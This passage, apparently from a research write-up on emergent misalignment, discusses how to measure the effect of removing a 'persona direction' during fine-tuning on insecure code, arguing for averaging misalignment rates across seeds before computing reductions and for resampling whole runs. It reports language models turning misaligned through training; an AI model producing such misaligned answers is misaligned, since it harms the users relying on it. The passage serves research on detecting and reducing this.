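The share also varies between training runs. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction during training on insecure code, misalignment fell by 66%, 85% and 80% in three seeds. These figures are fairly close, but all three seeds had become clearly misaligned without the intervention. In another seed, ordinary training produced only one misaligned answer out of 800. If blocking the persona there had left two, the reduction would have been −100%. The four reductions would then average 33%, while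 the reduction calculated from the average misalignment rates would be 76%. Researchers should therefore average the effects before dividing, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole training runs instead of individual answers.
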